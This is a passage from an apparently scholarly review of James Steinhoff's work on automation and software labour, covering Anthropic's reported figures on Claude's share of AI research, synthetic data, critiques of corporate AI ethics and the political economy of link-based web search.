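Anthropic's estimate from September 2026 is closer to Steinhoff's subject because it covers AI research as well as programming. By that estimate, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from practically none in February. Huamani (2026) explains in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that "leading" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude collaborated on about 90% of the work, doing large parts of it under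 close direction. Reuters reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that Anthropic plans to publish such measures regularly.

Claude doesn't fit the idea of synthetic automation neatly, however. Models like it learned to program largely from code that people had written and put online, which is closer to how Taylor captured workers' knowledge, though on a vast scale and without timing them. Developers also train these models by trial and error on problems a computer can check, which is much more like AutoML. The training on human code gives post-operaists a strong example, since programmers built up a shared stock of code, often without being told to, and companies turned it into a product. But sharing the code has not given those programmers any control over the companies.

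The evidence on skill is awkward for Steinhoff. In Braverman's theory, managers keep the planning for themselves and leave the execution to workers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, found nearly the reverse, with people making most of the decisions about what to do and Claude making most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. A machine learning scientist whom Steinhoff interviewed had similarly predicted that automation would let people in his field concentrate on higher-level problems.

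This may not last. If Claude can take a general instruction and do most of a research task, it is already making some of the decisions engineers used to make. Engineers may also lose skills they no longer practise. In January 2026 the engineer Boris Cherny said on X that Claude had written all his code for more than two months and that he no longer made even small edits by hand (Fortune, 2026).

*Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many software engineers, who then concentrate on reviewing code, supervising and harder problems. If he is right, AI has so far changed these engineers' jobs without making them obsolete. This doesn't refute Steinhoff, who expected the process to be gradual, but it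 doesn't confirm the stronger half of his conclusion either.

None of these figures measure pay or how much control engineers have over their work. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering in August 2026. An engineer who supervises some of them might have more freedom than Steinhoff's interviewees did, or might be under pressure to approve code faster. Finding out would require interviewing the engineers, as Steinhoff did in 2017, rather than counting lines of code.

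## The move to Dublin and the articles on synthetic data, AI ethics and web search

By the spring of 2023, Steinhoff had moved to Ireland. He is a lecturer/assistant professor in the School of Information and Communication Studies at University College Dublin and an Ad Astra Fellow, under a university scheme for recruiting early-career academics. He has continued to work on the subject of his thesis, and from May to July 2025 he was a research fellow in Berlin working on the automation of software production, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Ass. Prof. Dr. James Steinhoff*. But his articles since 2022 have mostly been about what technology companies get from people they don't employ, such as personal data, ethical advice and links between web pages.

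### Synthetic data

Companies that depend on data get much of it by watching people. The public and regulators increasingly resist this, so companies are looking for other sources. In *Toward a political economy of synthetic data*, Steinhoff (2022) examines one such source, synthetic data, which companies produce artificially instead of collecting from the world. *New Media & Society* published the article online in June 2022 and in print two years later.

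Susser and Seeman explain in *Critical Provocations for Synthetic Data* that synthetic data goes into other data processing systems, where it supplements or replaces measurements of the real world. This makes it different from the pictures and articles that AI produces for people to look at.

The factory that wanted software to spot cracked parts needed thousands of photographs on which inspectors had marked the cracks. A simulation could instead draw both the parts and the cracks, and since the program put each crack there, nobody would have to mark it. Simulations can also supply examples of rare events. Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, simulates "what if" versions of real traffic situations, as the media scholar Sam Hind describes.

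Steinhoff argues that synthetic data appeals partly because it gets around surveillance, but also because it suits what he sees as capital's tendency to run its own circuit with less and less human involvement. AutoML automates the design of models, and synthetic data could similarly automate collecting and labelling data.

This is also why he doubts that a capitalism that needs large amounts of data has to be "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's name for business that relies on harvesting personal information. In a footnote to his later article on AI ethics, he complains that Zuboff treats surveillance capitalism as a diseased form of an otherwise benevolent system. Steinhoff sees the pursuit of profit as constant and surveillance as one means to it, so a company could stop watching people and still replace its workers.

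In the same later article, he seems to contradict this by writing that the companies must keep collecting data to stay profitable. Perhaps both claims are true, but of different businesses. A company can train an image-recognition system on synthetic photographs, but advertisers want to know what real people are about to buy.

In 2025, Steinhoff and Hind published an article in *Big Data & Society* on the "reality gap", the engineering term for the difference between a simulation and the world. Later writers cite it for the point that the real world is always present in the making of synthetic data. Simulated cracks in car parts, for example, are useful only if they resemble real ones, and somebody has to examine real parts to check. This dependence on the real world hardly matters to the argument about surveillance when the data are pictures of car parts, but it matters a good deal when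 the data are about people, since a bank that wants realistic invented customers has to model them on its real ones.

Other scholars think the industry oversells synthetic data. Helm, Lipp and Pujadas (2024), in *Generating reality and silencing debate*, object to the idea that synthetic data can "solve" disputes about bias and privacy, because this idea shuts down political debate even though synthetic data is itself political. Their criticism applies more to the industry's promises than to Steinhoff's argument, since a technology can suit capital without solving the problems its sellers say it solves.

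### Profit against ethics

Large technology companies began to publish ethical principles for AI in 2016. The Cambridge Analytica scandal and the exposure of Google's work on drone vision, both in 2018, added to the public pressure on them. By early 2020 there were 167 sets of guidelines worldwide. Thilo Hagendorff analysed such guidelines and found that they concentrated on accountability, privacy and fairness, for which engineers could devise technical fixes. Almost none discussed care, welfare or ecology. Many critics accused the companies of "ethics washing", meaning that they talked about ethics for appearance's sake and carried on as before.

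In *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network*, Steinhoff (2023) accepts the charge that companies use AI ethics for publicity, but thinks it is incomplete. Many people who work on AI ethics are at universities, charities or small companies, and some are in open conflict with the large ones. Research on "greenwashing", the environmental equivalent, also suggests that the public is not easily fooled. He concludes that companies must be getting more from AI ethics than good publicity.

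Steinhoff starts from the circuit of capital and the competition that drives it. These constrain a firm whether it sells "ballistic missiles, soap or AI", and whatever its owner believes, so anything it spends on other goals weakens it. He cites the free-market economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1970 that the only social responsibility of business was to increase its profits. If Marx and Friedman both see a conflict between profit and ethics, he argues, nobody can resolve it except by letting companies define ethics to suit themselves. He adds, drawing on a history by Gabriel Abend, that business ethics has spent a century claiming the two are compatible without making the claim convincing.

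Steinhoff claims more than this argument proves. Marx's definition implies that a firm doesn't pursue ethical aims for their own sake, but not that every ethical demand costs it money. A bank whose software wrongly rejects reliable borrowers from a minority treats them unfairly and also loses the interest they would have paid. Steinhoff also omits Friedman's qualification that firms should make their money within the law and ethical custom.

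A more defensible claim would be that firms usually ignore ethical demands that are expensive and that their rivals can ignore. The article's evidence fits this well. Steinhoff cites a survey of 211 software companies, which found that ethics guidelines had no notable effect on what they did. He also interviewed people who work on AI ethics in universities, companies, grassroots groups and policy, though he uses most of this material only as background. One researcher compared big technology companies and their academic critics to tectonic plates that had moved in parallel for about ten years, until one slid under the other and caused earthquakes.

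### Rikap's theory of innovation networks

To explain what the companies gain, Steinhoff uses the economist Cecilia Rikap's concept of an "intellectual monopoly", a large firm, typically in software or pharmaceuticals, whose power comes from controlling knowledge. Such a firm sets the research agenda for its partners, which are universities and smaller companies, and turns most of the results into its own property. Rikap calls the partners a subordinated innovation network. They accept the arrangement because it is their best chance of survival. Steinhoff compares them to Apple's suppliers, who contribute to the iPhone from 43 countries but have no say in what the phone will be.

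Steinhoff takes his figures from Rikap and Bengt-Åke Lundvall. Up to 2019, Google had published 6,447 papers, with co-authors from 3,397 other organisations. It co-owned 65 of the 25,538 patents it had applied for or obtained, or about one in 400. Steinhoff concludes that Google is "evidently appropriating knowledge" from its partners.

The contrast is striking, but it doesn't establish that. Many papers never lead to a patent, the totals don't link particular papers to particular patents, and some of the co-authors' universities may hold patents of their own. The figures also cover Google's research in general, so they make Rikap's theory more plausible without showing that it applies to ethics.

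Steinhoff thinks AI ethics is a looser kind of network, like open-source software, from which large companies can benefit without a contract. Nobody has to tell the ethicists what to conclude, because any who decide that profit and ethics are irreconcilable make their own research pointless and risk losing any industry funding. Ethicists who want to continue must look for improvements that a company can accept. He calls this a form of planning, because the companies have set the limits in advance.

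Steinhoff argues that the results help companies deal with opposition. Zuboff describes how firms extend their data collection in four stages. They start collecting somewhere new, let people get used to it, make small concessions when there are protests, and then rearrange the project so that the old criticisms no longer seem to apply. According to Steinhoff, AI ethics supplies ideas for the last two stages.

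Suppose critics show that a company's face recognition software makes more mistakes with dark-skinned women. Outside researchers work out how to measure and correct the error, and the company adopts their method. Its product becomes fairer, more accurate and easier to sell, but nobody has dealt with the objection that the police shouldn't be scanning crowds in the first place.

The article most needs a real case of this kind. Steinhoff doesn't identify any outside ethics research that a large technology company took over and profited from. He acknowledges that this is "a theoretical paper" and that the argument would benefit from empirical work.

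### GPT-2 and the Microsoft team

The cases he does discuss are attempts to "operationalise" ethics, or turn principles into working procedures. Jessica Cussins Newman had praised two of them in a 2020 report for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI had released its language model GPT-2 in stages because people worried about malicious uses, and Microsoft had set up a committee called AETHER, with working groups through which employees could raise ethical concerns with management.

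By 2023, neither looked like a success to Steinhoff. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, its competitors hurried to release their own language models, while some employees complained publicly that the models weren't ready. Google's Bard gave a wrong answer when it was first shown to the public, and Alphabet's shares fell 7%, or about 100 billion dollars. Microsoft kept AETHER but laid off its entire Ethics and Society team, which was meant to apply the committee's principles to products. A Microsoft vice-president had told the team that the priority was to move OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed".

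These events are good evidence that competition overrides voluntary ethics, but much weaker evidence for an innovation network. The Microsoft team was already producing exercises, games and frameworks, and if these were valuable to the business, the company had a reason to keep the team. Steinhoff writes that ethics becomes "a luxury" once market pressure rises, which is closer to the ethics washing thesis than to the theory he wanted to replace it with. He might answer that Microsoft could let its own ethicists go because outsiders do the work more cheaply, but he offers no evidence of that.

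He is just as critical of proposals from outside the large companies. Cansu Canca, who founded the consultancy AI Ethics Lab, advises organisations to separate core values such as autonomy from instrumental ones such as privacy, and to consult an ethics expert when core values conflict. Steinhoff objects that her scheme allows for conflicts between values but not between values and the need to make money. Jessica Morley and colleagues admit that ethics tools add costs that may clash with short-term commercial incentives, but they think the effort is worthwhile because medicine has put ethical principles into practice. Steinhoff replies, following Brent Mittelstadt, that doctors and patients share basic interests, whereas AI companies and the public may not.

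Steinhoff's argument does not adequately answer the medical comparison. Drug companies are intellectual monopolies in Rikap's own account, and they compete for profit. Yet they comply when regulators require ethical approval before they test a drug on people, partly because their rivals have to comply too. Steinhoff's argument leaves out laws that bind every competitor, as does the claim in *Inhuman Power* that only revolution would help.

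Rodrigo Ochigame, one of Steinhoff's own sources, argued in 2019 that Silicon Valley promoted ethical AI to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. Companies would have had little reason to do this if they thought such restrictions made no difference. Steinhoff mentions Keynes's view that governments must restrain capitalism, but he doesn't consider whether they could do so in the case of AI.

Steinhoff concludes that "AI ethics as it stands is a dead-end enterprise". He writes that any interesting version would have to start from the conflict between accumulating capital and human flourishing, and refuse to give capital priority.

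*BuzzFeed’s AI-Produced Content Experiment Is a Glimpse Into a Bleak Future*, a Truthout article for general readers, calls ethical AI "a dead-end endeavor" and uses the same remark from Friedman. It is probably by Steinhoff, whom Truthout lists among its authors. The article discusses a January 2023 memo in which BuzzFeed's chief executive announced that the company would use ChatGPT to help make quizzes and other content. The company's value rose by 150%. The article calls ChatGPT a significant scientific and engineering triumph, but says it is bleak that the first use investors got excited about was making clickbait with less labour.

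### Voluntary restraint and AI safety

The staged release of GPT-2 only delayed a product. If a company instead removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to limit misuse, and the model became measurably worse at hacking, the company would have done more than talk, which would be awkward for Steinhoff's argument. But it might not lose much, since a model that is less useful to criminals may be easier to sell to everyone else. A harder test of his argument would be a company that gave up something whose loss would drive customers away.

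Such decisions concern AI safety at least as much as AI ethics, but the 2023 article contains little about Steinhoff's view of safety research. It mentions safety only in passing, for example as one item in Google's list of principles, and does not assess work on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people intend. A reader could extend the argument to safety researchers who rely on company money, but Steinhoff doesn't do so there.

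### Web search

*On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search* (Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes, 2024) examines what happened when search engines began to rank pages by the links between them. Steinhoff wrote it with two researchers at Queen's University Belfast.

Early search engines such as AltaVista mostly matched the words in a query with the words on a page, so website owners stuffed their pages with keywords. In the late 1990s Google introduced PageRank, which scores each page's importance by the links to it. More links raise the score, and links from high-scoring pages count for more. Google combines this score with word matching, so a page with many links from high-scoring pages can rank above one that fits the query better.

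Google treated a link as a sort of recommendation. But once links determined which pages people saw, website owners began to buy them or to offer discounts in exchange for reviews. Deepak P and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it for control.

Deepak P and colleagues argue that link-based search favours commercial sites, especially the largest, and gradually becomes less useful for finding information. Suppose a botanist and a garden shop each have a page about roses. The shop can afford to buy links because some of the extra visitors will buy plants, and it can spend that income on more links. The botanist earns nothing from visitors, so the botanist's page slips down the results however good it is.

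The mechanism is believable, but the paper doesn't measure it. Deepak P and colleagues concede that they don't know what effect, if any, the trade in links has had on the structure of the web as a whole. One of their best examples comes from other researchers, who searched for "paris stockholm" and got a first page full of flights. Bought links could explain that result, but so could the possibility that most people who type those words want flights.

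The paper's account of labour departs further from Steinhoff's earlier work. Google pays the programmers who write its matching algorithms, but it doesn't pay the millions of people who improve its rankings by adding links to their websites. Because the web keeps changing, Google constantly needs their work. Deepak P and colleagues therefore describe the move to link-based search as a shift towards living labour, whereas Steinhoff's work on AutoML and synthetic data had been about companies learning to do without it. They also cite Pasquinelli, who in 2009 described Google as collecting rent on a "common intellect". This is much closer to the Italian tradition than anything in *Automation and Autonomy*.
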